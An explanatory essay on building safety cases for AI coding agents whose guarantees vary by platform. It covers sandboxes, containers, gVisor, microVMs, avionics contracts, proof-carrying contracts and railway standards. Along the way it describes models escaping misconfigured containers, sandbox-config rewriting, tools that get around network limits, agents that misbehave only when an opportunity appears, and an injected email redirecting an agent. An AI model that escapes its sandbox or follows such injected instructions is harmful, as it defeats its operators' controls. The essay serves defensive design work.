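# Safety cases for AI agents whose guarantees differ by deployment environment

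## What a safety case is and what isolation does for an AI agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted it, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Since 2024, researchers and developers have been adapting it to advanced AI systems. Some of those systems are agents, which are AI models connected to tools they use to act, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a file system.

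Suppose a company gives its programmers a coding agent. On one laptop, the agent's commands run inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks the network and only lets them change files in one project folder. On another laptop, the same commands run without a sandbox and with all of the user's permissions. The company wants to say that "the agent is safe". On the first laptop, this could mean that a bad command can damage one folder at worst. On the second, it would have to mean that the agent never issues a bad command, or that somebody always stops it in time. A test that supports one of these claims may provide no evidence for the other.

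### The parts of a safety case

The British Ministry of Defence's definition, which Feakins and colleagues quote, ties safety to "a given application in a given operating environment". By that standard, a claim that an agent is safe must specify what the agent is used for and where it runs. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) likewise list scope as one of the four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch for an AI model, the scope covers who can access the model, which safeguards are running, and how far the model's capabilities may improve before the developer must write a new case. They presume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

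A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some particular thing. Evidence consists of artefacts that establish facts, such as test results or a configuration file, and the argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a statement on which the argument relies without proving it. The context is the environment, configuration and use for which the author asserts the claim. For the sandboxed laptop, a very small (and invented) safety case might run:

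- Claim: The agent cannot change files outside the project folder.
- Context: Version 3 of the agent, on the company's Linux laptops, with the sandbox switched on.
- Argument: Every command the agent runs passes through the sandbox, and the sandbox permits writing only in that folder.
- Evidence: The sandbox's configuration file, and a test in which the agent attempted 200 writes elsewhere and all of them failed.
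- Assumption: The operating system enforces the sandbox's rules correctly.

On the open laptop, the test report is still accurate, but the argument is false because no sandbox keeps the agent's commands from reaching the rest of the disk.

Assumptions are easy to overlook when a case divides its subject into parts. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of an aircraft component that engineers show to be safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument works only if the component has no other mode of operation. Similarly, a case that treats an agent on macOS, Linux and Windows in turn must assume that nobody runs the agent anywhere else, and a single session on a rented cloud server would make that assumption false. Rushby points out that an assumption differs little logically from any other supporting claim,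 since all of them must be true for the conclusion to follow. In practice they differ in who checks them. According to Adelard, the British firm that developed one of the two common notations for safety cases, an author can use an explicit assumption to mark a point that another party addresses, which for an agent is often whoever administers the computer.

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of possible unexpected turbulence higher up, which is a defeater for the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. For the coding agent, a defeater might be that programmers can start it with the sandbox switched off. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which only give reason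 to doubt it. A log showing that the agent altered a file in another folder would rebut the claim that the agent is confined. Learning that all 200 test writes took place under an older sandbox configuration would undercut the claim, because the agent may well be confined but the test is no longer evidence of it. Moving an agent to a new platform typically produces undercutting defeaters, because the evidence was gathered elsewhere.

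*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a stricter way of building safety cases, requires a comprehensive search for defeaters (doubts about the case) and a record of how each was answered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies that method to AI. It treats a claim, and every claim above it, as unsupported until the team has refuted the defeater, changed the system or the argument to overcome it, or accepted it as a residual doubt. Under this rule, a doubt about the sandbox on one model of laptop is enough to leave the claim "the agent is safe" unsupported for the whole company. If the safety case makes a separate claim for each platform, only the claim for that platform becomes unsupported. Gohar and colleagues also want every defeater recorded with the operating context in which it applies, so that reviewers neither ignore it nor apply it to systems it does not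 affect.

Two notations for such arguments recur in the literature. One is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *What is the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)?* describes a diagram that breaks goals (claims) into sub-goals until a "solution", meaning an item of evidence, can support each one directly. Strategy elements explain how a goal was broken down, and separate elements hold context, assumptions and justifications. The other is Adelard's Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which uses the three kinds of element in its name. Rushby finds that the diagrams differ mainly in their shapes and the direction of their arrows, while CAE puts more stress on justifying each step in words and GSN more on the overall structure. The five-line case above can be written in either notation. GSN has a separate element for the case's context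 line, although engineers have disputed exactly what that element means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses CAE for a coding agent and requires a description of the "system-in-context", the system together with its surroundings.

### Why the control argument depends on the platform

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort arguments that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe into four groups. An inability argument is that the system could not cause one in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given the safeguards around it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause one even though it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers shown to be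 credible.

If an inability argument succeeds, it holds on both laptops. Clymer and colleagues require it to hold even if the system were running on an unmonitored server with a great deal of computing power. But they are writing about catastrophes, and the argument can hardly be made for the ordinary harms of a coding agent, because any model that can use a shell can run the command that deletes a home folder.

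Trustworthiness is a claim about the model, so it also carries over between platforms, but the evidence for it may carry over less well. That evidence comes from watching the model behave, possibly somewhere other than where it is deployed. Clymer and colleagues describe systems that misbehave only when they see a real opportunity. If evaluators observed an agent only inside a sealed sandbox, where no such opportunity existed, its good conduct there is weak evidence of how it would behave on the open laptop.

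The platform is one of the premises of a control argument. The developers first state what the safeguards prevent. They then assume that the model and some of its users are pursuing their best available strategy for causing harm. A red team (a group that attacks a system to test it) lists ways they might get round the safeguards and designs test tasks that anyone following those strategies would need to be able to perform. The developers train the model specifically to do these tasks and show that it still fails. They must also argue that it will keep failing for as long as the deployment lasts, and that the red team was good enough at finding strategies. The argument holds only if nobody steals the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it up), since a thief could run the model with no safeguards at all. Running the agent on an unsandboxed laptop similarly removes a safeguard,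 even if nobody steals the weights.

Isolation is the simplest kind of control. It consists of technical limits, enforced from outside the agent, on what the agent can read, change or contact. Clymer and colleagues split the argument from isolation into two claims: that the system can affect the world only through a small number of intended channels, and that it cannot cause unacceptable harm through them. The second claim needs its own evidence, however strong the isolation is. An agent confined to a secure virtual machine can still submit a back door if it is allowed to submit code to the company's product. Developers cannot simply close the channels because, as Clymer and colleagues observe, most intellectual work requires some interaction with the world. Each channel that makes the agent more useful also adds to what developers must show in the safety case.

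Feakins and colleagues object that this whole literature tries to justify safety at the moment of deployment, whereas engineers in established industries build the justification from early design through to decommissioning. The objection is especially strong for isolation, because an administrator can reconfigure a sandbox the day after the test, and a case that ends at release has no place to record the change.

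### Four forms of isolation

Programs normally use disks and network cards through system calls, which are requests that the kernel, the core of the operating system, carries out. An agent makes system calls when it opens a file, starts another program or connects to a website. The main forms of isolation differ in which kernel receives those calls and how much of the host, the underlying computer, can be reached through that kernel.

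A process sandbox runs the agent's commands as ordinary programs on the host, and the host's kernel restricts them. On Linux, seccomp can filter system calls and Landlock can limit access to files. The commands still share the host's kernel and anything else the rules leave open. The sandbox works only if the rules apply to every program the agent starts, the rules are tight enough, and the part of the kernel that remains exposed has no exploitable flaw. According to gVisor, an open-source isolation project, tight rules are hard to write because the filter has to match the system calls of the particular program, and a generic filter that suits most programs leaves most of the kernel exposed. Coding agents make this harder because they run compilers, package installers and test suites that nobody listed beforehand.

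A container gives the commands their own view of the machine, with a separate file tree, list of running programs and network. But it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can still provide a way out, and its isolation also depends on its settings. *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, reports that such models reliably broke out of containers with common misconfigurations. AISI ran each container inside a virtual machine for these tests. Shared folders are another weak point. Inspect, AISI's open-source software for testing models, blocks Docker containers by default from writing to the host's folders. AISI's *Sandboxing* documentation explains that an agent with write access could rewrite the file that defines the sandbox and so give later runs more privileges. The documentation also leaves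 security updates for Docker, the container runtime and the host's operating system to the user. This is a condition of use, a requirement that a supplier places on whoever installs or operates its product.

gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program in user space, outside the host's kernel, and reimplements the Linux system calls in a different programming language. When a program in the sandbox asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and answers, and the host's kernel receives no call at all. Other requests do lead the Sentry to make calls of its own to the host, from a short permitted list, but it never passes the program's call through. An attacker would therefore have to exploit the Sentry and the host's kernel together, and the two have no code in common. The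 host still supplies the processor, the resource limits and any files that the operator has mapped into the sandbox. gVisor's *Security Model* leaves hardware attacks to the host's defences and asks operators to set network policy at the level of the container. The sandbox must also actually start. A flaw in the software that launches containers could launch one without gVisor, and nothing inside gVisor would prevent it.

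A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls access between it and the host. Cloud services have long used virtual machines to separate customers, and some newer products run each agent in a slimmed-down version called a "microVM". In the one described in Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent cannot see the host's processes or any files outside the virtual machine. The virtual machine still shares the processor, the hypervisor, the software that imitates disks and network cards, and any folder the user passes in. gVisor's introduction calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but says they use much more memory and are much less efficient. Its *Security Model* adds that the code imitating hardware devices can be more complex than a simple system call and just as exploitable. The gVisor project has an interest in that comparison, but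 a safety case that relies on a virtual machine still needs to specify the hypervisor, the devices and the shared folders.

The folders matter particularly with coding agents. A University of Cambridge staff guide to Docker's sandboxes lists the project's working files as available inside the microVM, along with whatever network access the current policy allows. An agent can therefore damage the files it was brought in to work on. It can also leave harmful code in the project, and if the programmer later runs that code on the host, the code will have escaped the microVM without defeating the hypervisor.

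### Tools, host and network

A ranking from process sandbox to virtual machine measures only how hard it is to break out onto the host. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it can execute code), host (whether it can escape into or compromise the host system), and network (which outside systems, including the internet, it can reach). The toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes (software that manages many containers) for more complex set-ups, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Inspect and the model stay outside the sandbox and send commands into it.

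Four configurations show how far the axes can vary independently. Three are from Inspect, and the fourth is from Hawk, the system used for in-house tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

| Configuration | Tools | Host | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect, "local" | Those the tester supplies | No isolation: commands run in the tester's own file system | Whatever the host can reach |
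| Inspect, Docker with automatic settings | Those the tester supplies; a web search tool runs outside the container | Container on the host's kernel | None from inside the container |
| Inspect, Docker with the tester's own settings file and no network entry | As above | Container on the host's kernel | Outbound internet access |
| Hawk, "strict", all domains allowed | Web search by the model's provider needs separate permission | Locked down | Any internet domain |

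Inspect's "local" option provides no host isolation of its own, and AISI's *Sandboxes* page restricts it to evaluations that are already running inside another sandbox, which provides that isolation. The setting is still "local" when there is no outer sandbox, so it doesn't show whether an evaluation is isolated from the host.

The two Docker rows differ in one entry. Inspect's automatic settings turn off the container's network. A settings file supplied by the tester replaces them entirely, and Docker allows outbound connections by default. A tester who supplies a file only to raise the memory limit can therefore open the network without changing the host axis. Even when the network is off, the restriction applies only to processes inside the container, according to AISI's documentation. The web search tool and any custom tool code that runs in the main evaluation process can still reach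 the internet. An evaluator who tested only the container could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had no internet access.

Hawk's "strict" level suits an agent that might attack the machine it runs on, but when every domain is allowed, it does little about an agent that might upload a stolen file. The setting's name also doesn't fully describe what a given installation does. METR gives different instructions depending on whether the installation offers Kata, software that runs containers inside small virtual machines. A safety case that cites "strict isolation" must therefore specify whether it means isolation from the host machine or from the network, and on which installation.

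### Claims that hold only in a stated context

If protection varies this much between settings, a safety claim has to state the setting it applies to. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and drew up a taxonomy of claims. Two forms of claim in it suit agents that run on several platforms. Both are context-bound, meaning they are asserted only for a stated environment, configuration or use.

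A constrained claim holds under particular operating conditions. The authors' example is a system that is safe when it handles text-only inputs from internal sources and only authorised employees use it. For the coding agent, the claim could read, "The agent cannot change files outside the project folder when it runs on the company's Linux laptops with the sandbox on and no other folder shared." This is an if-then statement, so before relying on it for a given laptop, someone has to establish that the laptop meets the conditions. On the open laptop, the statement is still true but gives no protection. The claim doesn't require the agent or the computer to detect that the conditions aren't met, so a user can easily go on believing that it applies.

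An envelope-constrained claim also requires the system to detect when its safety conditions no longer hold. Under such a claim, the system is safe while it stays within a validated range of operation, the envelope, and it moves to a safe state when it leaves that range, for instance by halting or handing over to a person. For an agent, the claim might be: "The agent is safe to run unattended while the sandbox is active and the network is closed. A monitor checks both before each command, and if either check fails, the agent stops and waits for its user." On the open laptop, the check would fail and the agent would stop before running its first command.

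To claim that protection, the author must show that the agent is safe inside the envelope, that the monitor detects departures from it, and that stopping is safe, which may be untrue if the agent halts halfway through moving a database. Detection and stopping together must also take less time than the harm does, and a command can delete a folder in well under a second. A monitor that checks the sandbox once a minute would leave most of that minute uncovered, which is why the example checks before each command.

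The form of claim an author can honestly use depends on the fallback, which is what happens when a safeguard cannot start. If the agent refuses to run without its sandbox, it fails closed, and an envelope-constrained claim is at least possible. If it runs anyway, it fails open, and the author can make only a constrained claim, with the user responsible for checking that the condition holds.

Lee and colleagues also describe "control-based" claims, in which external design choices limit what the system can do. One of their examples is that a system "cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints". Because this claim states no condition, it could be mistaken for a fact about the model. Under their taxonomy, a refusal trained into the model is intrinsic, while one that comes from a wrapper or filter around it is control-based. The wrapper may be missing on another machine, so for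 an agent that runs on several platforms, it is safer to write a control-based claim as a constrained one, with the wrapper and its settings named in the condition. Lee and colleagues allow such combinations because they do not intend their categories to be mutually exclusive.

Conditional claims backed by test results were the most common form in the reviewed studies. No more than about a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring of the system in operation. An envelope-constrained claim needs that link, so anyone writing one for an agent will find few worked examples.

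## Avionics: separate safety arguments joined by contracts

A company that writes a conditional claim for each platform still has to join those claims into one safety case and revise it whenever a platform changes. Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they moved to Integrated Modular Avionics, a design in which many aircraft functions share a set of processors and engineers can move a function from one processor to another. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) proposed splitting the safety case into modules that follow the parts of the system, so that engineers could replace the argument for one part and keep the others. Kelly also considered two more obvious approaches, but justifying every possible configuration costs too much for all but very small systems, and justifying a single configuration and starting again after each change wastes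 the flexibility that made shared processors attractive.

### The mission-computer study

The Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium of aerospace companies that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics UK, tried this on a real aircraft with funding from the British Ministry of Defence. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) report in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification* that, for all but trivial changes, the cost of certifying an altered system depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The companies wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

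IAWG built a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft that the ministry was buying from BAE Systems. It did this alongside the conventional safety case, so the aircraft project never depended on an untried method. The engineers first listed changes they expected over the aircraft's life, such as new requirements from aircrew or regulators, hardware going out of production, and undiscovered faults. They narrowed the list by likelihood, size and relation to safety, then drew the module boundaries where they would best contain the remaining changes. The benefit therefore depends on the forecast, because a boundary that contains a change of processor may not contain a change in how two applications communicate.

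For each software element, the engineers then recorded what it guarantees and what it depends on. Suppose element A provides guarantee G1 if dependency D1 is met, and element B provides G2 if D2 and D3 are met. If G1 satisfies D2, the engineers can link the two elements, but they still need something to satisfy D1 and D3. They can't rely on a guarantee until all of its dependencies are satisfied. If they overlook a dependency, an incomplete chain can look complete. The engineers searched for dependencies by hand, which IAWG judged adequate for this computer, though the group would want a more formal search where the risk was higher.

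Modules about physical parts of the system often contained claims about particular properties, but none about safety. The engineers had a safety argument for the system only once they joined the modules. A platform module for an AI agent could work the same way. It would contain the claim that programs in the container have no outbound network, and the argument that uses the module would address whether that makes the agent safe.

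The study showed that engineers can build a modular case for a computer of this kind, but it didn't measure any savings. Fenn and colleagues expected lower costs, but IAWG was still developing the method for re-certifying a system one change at a time.

### Public goals, away goals and contracts

The modular version of Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) divides a module's goals into public ones, which are claims that other modules may rely on, and private ones. Having few public goals makes the effects of a change easier to trace, while having many makes the module easier to reuse. IAWG recommended that only a module's owner be able to change which of its goals are public.

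An away goal is a reference in one module to a goal that another module defines and supports. In Kelly's example, the top-level module contains the argument that a system is safe because each of its functions is safe. This argument holds only if the functions are independent, so the module includes the away goal "All functions are independent", which a separate module supports.

IAWG found that away goals tie modules together too tightly. If module A refers to a goal in module B, the owners of A have to edit their module whenever the owners of B restructure theirs. Kelly had also proposed safety case contracts, which avoid this problem. Module A refers to the contract, and the contract identifies the goal in B that supports A. When B changes, the engineers update the contract instead of A.

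Kelly's contracts were tables. Each listed the participating modules, the goals matched between them, the context and evidence the engineers judged consistent, and any cross-references they had resolved. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the tables had no place for the reasoning that connects one goal to another, which can be complex, and that readers of the GSN diagrams couldn't see the links. IAWG therefore had to replace each table with a small GSN argument. In their example, the applications module needs the claim "Architecture prevents undesired communications between applications", and the architecture module offers a claim about partitioning, which keeps programs on a shared computer apart. The contract cites both as away goals, adds a justification of why the second satisfies the first, and lists the context of each.

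The notation now includes contract modules. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists new symbols for them, along with "away assumptions", which repeat one module's assumption inside a contract so that readers can see it there. Its example contract includes a justification that the context of the supporting goals is consistent with the context of the goal that needs support.

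### When the two modules have different contexts

That justification is the hardest part to write. In IAWG's example, a context note deep in the architecture module limits the partitioning argument to two partitions, p and q. A reader who saw only the public goal would think it covered every partition. The contract must therefore include both the context a goal inherits from above and any restriction introduced in the argument below it. Kelly blames the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket on this sort of omission, in which engineers reused a component without exposing the assumptions built into it.

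Kelly required the contexts of the joined modules to be consistent. IAWG found this very hard to argue, because teams working separately on different things hardly ever describe the same context. For example, the architecture module might refer to operating system modes that the applications team has never heard of. IAWG's test was whether the offered goal satisfies the need throughout the context of the need. It must also be possible for the contexts to be true at the same time.

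An invented example shows how the two tests differ. An agent module needs "no outbound network", and a platform module offers a guarantee with exactly the same wording but a context that doesn't match the agent module's.

| Agent module's context | Platform module's context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the operating system | Linux hosts with a named kernel version | No conflict, but somebody must check the kernel on each host |
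| The need covers shell commands and a web search tool | The offer covers programs inside the container | The search tool runs outside the container, so the offer meets only part of the need |
| Users may supply their own settings file | The container uses its automatic settings | The offer lapses for any user who supplies a file |
| The agent program runs in the container and calls a model hosted elsewhere | The container has no network connection | Both cannot be true of a working agent |

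Only the last row contains a contradiction. The contexts in the third row are consistent because both are true whenever nobody supplies a settings file. But the agent module also covers users who do supply one, and the platform module's offer does not apply to them. Two contexts are consistent if at least one situation fits both, but the company can rely on the offer only if the platform module's context includes every situation in the agent module's context.

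The company could resolve these differences by moving the agent program out of the container, forbidding users' own settings files and treating the search tool separately. The contract might then run:

- Need, from the agent module: Shell commands issued by the agent have no outbound network.
- Offer, from the platform module: Programs inside the container have no outbound network.
- Justification: The agent program runs outside the container and sends every shell command into it.
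- Context: Linux hosts with the named kernel version, automatic container settings, no settings file from the user.
- Still unsupported: The web search tool, which needs a claim from another module.

If the company later replaces the container with a virtual machine, it has to rewrite the platform module and this contract, but not the agent module. Whoever runs the hosts also has to meet the conditions in the context line, much as a railway has to meet conditions passed on by its signalling suppliers.

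### What belongs in a context box

A contract can collect context correctly only if everyone agrees what a context box means. *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (Graydon, 2014) shows that users of GSN did not agree. One of the standard's own diagrams attaches a context box labelled "Control System Definition" to the goal "Control System is acceptably safe to operate". Graydon finds three possible readings. The argument's writer may be asserting that the system in operation matches the definition, which could be false. The writer may only be identifying which system the goal is about, which is neither true nor false. Or the writer may be pointing to a document for details, in which case the effect on the argument depends on what the reader looks up.

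The GSN standard forbids using context to support a claim, which rules out the first reading. But a well-known method for building safety arguments, by Richard Hawkins and colleagues, depends on something close to this use of context, because attaching a list of hazards as context amounts to claiming that the list is the hazard list for this system and is good enough for the argument.

Graydon describes how this could cause harm when two reviewers divide a large safety case between them. The first thinks the hazard list only explains a term, and so sees nothing to check. The second reads the context as a claim that the list is complete, but assumes the first reviewer has checked it. Neither checks the list, and the system goes into service with a hazard that nobody has dealt with.

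Readers can miss an unproved statement in a context box because they take it for background information. The standard gives an example of this misuse. Under a goal that a system fails less than once in a million years, an author puts the context "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. The claimed failure rate may depend entirely on that statement being true. In an assumption box, readers would at least have seen that the argument relies on the statement without proving it. Context also applies to every goal below the one it is attached to, so a whole branch of the argument may depend on the statement.

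Graydon proposes using context only to explain terms. Every context box has the form "X : Y", where X is a phrase used in the argument and Y is what it means. Reviewers judge the argument as though every X were replaced by Y. A term may have only one explanation in any part of the argument, and writers should avoid labels whose everyday meaning could mislead. Anything that could be true or false goes into a goal, an assumption or a justification.

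Graydon reworks a safety argument for an insulin pump. The original argument covered all "credible hazards" and attached a list of them as context. Graydon instead defines "identified credible hazards" as those in the hazard log, and adds a separate goal, "Hazard log contains all credible hazards", which needs its own evidence. Graydon thinks the change is worth the wordier diagram. Few published safety cases were available for testing the proposal, so Graydon couldn't establish that it covers everything people use context boxes for.

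The same substitution applies to the phrase "runs in a sandbox". The author replaces "sandbox" with a full description, such as "a container with version 3 of the settings file and no network connection", and then checks what role the resulting sentence plays in the argument.

A statement that only picks out which sessions a claim covers is a definition of scope. For example, a sandboxed session might be defined as one whose commands run in a specified kind of container. This definition cannot be false, and it doesn't indicate how many sessions meet it. It needs no evidence, but as with any constrained claim, someone must still show that a particular session fits it.

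The sentence is a premise if the argument uses it as a fact about the sessions people actually run. "Every session on a company laptop is sandboxed" could be false, and if it is, the company's conclusion about its laptops fails. The author may record the premise as an assumption if somebody else, such as the laptops' administrator, has agreed to check it. Otherwise it is a claim that needs evidence, as it also is when the author's own software is supposed to make it true. For example, a developer whose agent starts the sandbox has to show that the sandbox starts and what the agent does if it doesn't.

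### Guarantees that depend on the environment

Contracts can also describe a component before anyone knows where it will run. Sljivo (2018), in *Assurance Aware Contract-based Design for Safety-Critical Systems*, another work from Mälardalen, separates contracts that matter for every system from those specific to some systems. Sljivo and colleagues call the first strong contracts and the second weak contracts. Both take an assume-guarantee form, in which a component promises a property provided that its surroundings meet an assumption:

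- Strong contract: if A, then G. Nobody may use the component where A is false, so G holds in every permitted environment.
- Weak contract: if A and B, then H. The component may run where B is false, but H is then no longer guaranteed.

For a coding agent, A might be that users start it through the company's launcher, and G that the launcher logs every shell command. A weak contract could add that if commands also run in a container with networking disabled (B), they cannot send data out of the machine (H). On a laptop without the container, the company still has G but not H. If users can bypass the launcher on a laptop, the company should not run the agent there. The company can add a weak contract for each platform without changing the strong one.

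Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, devised conditional safety certificates so that systems could work out for themselves, while running, which assumptions hold. The certificates are meant for systems that connect to one another only after they leave the factory, when no engineer is present to assess the combination. Safety engineers write the possible guarantees in advance and attach a Boolean condition to each. Some conditions are demands on other systems, and some are facts that the system can check on the spot. At run time, software evaluates the conditions and selects the best guarantee whose condition is true.

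An agent's certificate might use three conditions: the sandbox is active (S), the outbound network is off (N), and a person approves each command (U). The engineers write two guarantees using these conditions. The stronger guarantee requires S and N, and states that commands can neither change files outside the project nor send data out. The weaker guarantee requires S and U, and states that commands cannot change files outside the project and can send data out only with a person's approval.

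| S: sandbox active | N: network off | U: person approves | Guarantee selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Stronger |
| Yes | No | Yes | Weaker |
| Yes | No | No | None, so the agent does not start |
| No | Either | Either | None, so the agent does not start |

This resembles the envelope-constrained claim described earlier, but adds an intermediate level between full operation and stopping. It has the same weakness. If the software determines S by checking whether the sandbox is enabled in the settings, it will select the stronger guarantee on a machine where the sandbox crashed at start-up. The software should instead try a forbidden write, and repeat the evaluation if anything changes during the session.

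### Contracts with a proof for each action

In the methods so far, engineers write the argument and the agent plays no part in it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) describes a system in which the agent must justify each action before taking it. The parties write their agreement as precise conditions on a set of records. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call will not violate those conditions. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

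The running example is a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the family's passport to be sent only to the consulate, and allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no recorded rating. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5. Later, a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the agent tries to. The Airlock rejects this too, without having to detect the trick, because there is no valid proof that the address is approved.

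The statement that the agent has to prove comes from the contract and from a model of the tool. Let *s* be the recorded state before the call and *i* the input. Let D(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that the model allows the state *s′* at some moment during the call, and let C(*s′*) mean that *s′* satisfies the contract. The agent must prove that:

1. at least one state *s′* satisfies D(*i*, *s*, *s′*); and
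2. for every *s′*, if D(*i*, *s*, *s′*), then C(*s′*).

The first condition is needed because, if the model didn't cover the call, no state would satisfy D, and the second condition would be true simply because it had no cases to test. Some of the state, such as the contents of the passport, may be hidden from the agent, so the proof has to work for every permitted state that would look the same to the agent. It also has to allow for changes that occur while the Airlock checks the proof.

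The proofs cover only records, and the hotel could have charged an extra fee even if the recorded payment was within budget. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore list seven assumptions that connect the proofs to the world.

| Assumption | What must be true | A way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false statement through |
| Coverage | Each tool's model includes every state the tool can produce | The model of the payment tool omits a fee |
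| Initialisation and control | The Airlock's own routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it there between calls | The routine waits too long and misses a deadline |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Somebody swaps the input after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain a valid description of the world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
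| Adequacy | If valid records satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the intended sense | The contract omits a limit that safety requires |
| Isolation | The agent acts on the world only through the Airlock | The agent deletes emails while a tool is reading the mailbox |

The paper uses the first four assumptions to prove that the records satisfy the contract at every moment until the contract closes. Fidelity and adequacy extend the result from the records to the world. Isolation extends it to every agent, including a malicious one. Without isolation, the tool models would have to cover everything the agent could do directly. If the agent could break the contract directly, the Airlock could never approve a call.

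According to the paper, the usual way to isolate the agent is to run it in a container or lightweight virtual machine. This must have no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords, and no network route except to the company hosting the agent's model, if the contract permits that. By the rule above, the claim that the agent "runs in a sandbox" needs evidence. On a laptop with no sandbox, an agent that found the family's card details could pay for the hotel itself, bypassing the Airlock. The permitted route to the model's host also matters, because that company receives whatever the agent sends it.

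One proposal for coverage and fidelity is to use reusable "capability modules", each of which packages a tool with its model and the conditions under which the model is right. In a payment module, the routine writes each instruction into a protected register before sending it, and only the Airlock holds the password for issuing payments, so every instruction the payment company can act on is in the register. To show that the charges stay within budget, the parties also need the payment company to respect the limit in each instruction. Other modules depend on a booking service sending only permitted kinds of reply, or on a mail service keeping messages until the agent has processed them.

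Anyone combining two modules must check that running one causes no change that the other's guarantees rule out. Kelly adapted this requirement for safety cases in 2001, and both works trace it to "rely-guarantee" reasoning, developed by the computer scientist Cliff Jones, in which each component declares what it relies on and what it guarantees. The parties then arrange the remaining conditions in a tree. For each condition, they prove it, name somebody responsible for it, take measures to make failure less likely, or agree to accept the risk. If the payment company changes its access rules, the parties can use the tree to find which contracts to review.

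The authors have checked their definitions and theorems in the proof language Lean. They leave practical trials for later, including tests of whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether people can write contracts that express what they want.

### Matching statements and true statements

A safety case contract establishes that one statement meets the need expressed in another, but not that either is true. The platform module's claim of "no outbound network" would still meet the agent module's need even if an administrator had reopened the network that morning. Sljivo likewise points out that after checking components' contracts against each other, engineers still need separate evidence that the system behaves as the contracts describe.

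Formal proof reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A proof can show that total spending stays within budget if the payment company respects its limits, but it can't make the company respect them. Ciliberto and colleagues cite research that traced failures in formally verified systems to mistaken specifications and interactions with unverified components. The sandbox around an agent is often one of these unverified components. To support the claim "no outbound network", someone has to try to open a connection from inside the container on the machine being used, and try again after the settings change.

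## Railway signalling: generic safety cases and their conditions of use

Railways install the same signalling equipment in many places, so a device that works beside one main line may later go to a mountain branch with colder winters, longer cables and different trains. The supplier can test the device but not the sites, which may not have been chosen yet. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related electronic signalling, therefore provides for safety cases at three levels, and the author of each lists the conditions that the next party must meet. These lists serve much the same purpose as the contracts between avionics modules, except that the two sides are usually different companies.

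### Three levels of safety case

A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment wherever a railway might use it. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as detecting trains with a standard arrangement of sensors and computers. A specific application safety case covers one installation at a named place, including its wiring, settings and trains.

For an axle counter, a device that detects trains by counting their wheels, the levels might divide the work like this:

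| Level | What the author may claim | What the author must leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Generic product | The device counts correctly within stated limits, and reports the track as occupied if it detects a fault in itself | Which trains, cables, climate and settings it will meet |
| Generic application | Devices arranged and configured by these rules can show whether a section of track is free | Whether a particular site follows the rules |
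| Specific application | The installation at this station, as built, is acceptably safe | Operating and maintaining it properly for as long as it is in use |

The generic levels save repeated work. A 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026) defines cross-acceptance as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. According to BSI's *BS EN 50129* (2026), the British version of the standard, cross-acceptance is meant for generic products and generic applications, not for specific applications.

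For the coding agent, the program is the generic product, the agent running in a container on Linux laptops is a generic application, and the agent on one company's laptops, as its administrators have set them up, is a specific application. The developer could write the safety cases for the first two once for all customers. Either case could require the container's network to be off, but only the third could include evidence that it is off on this company's laptops.

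### An axle counter from factory to line

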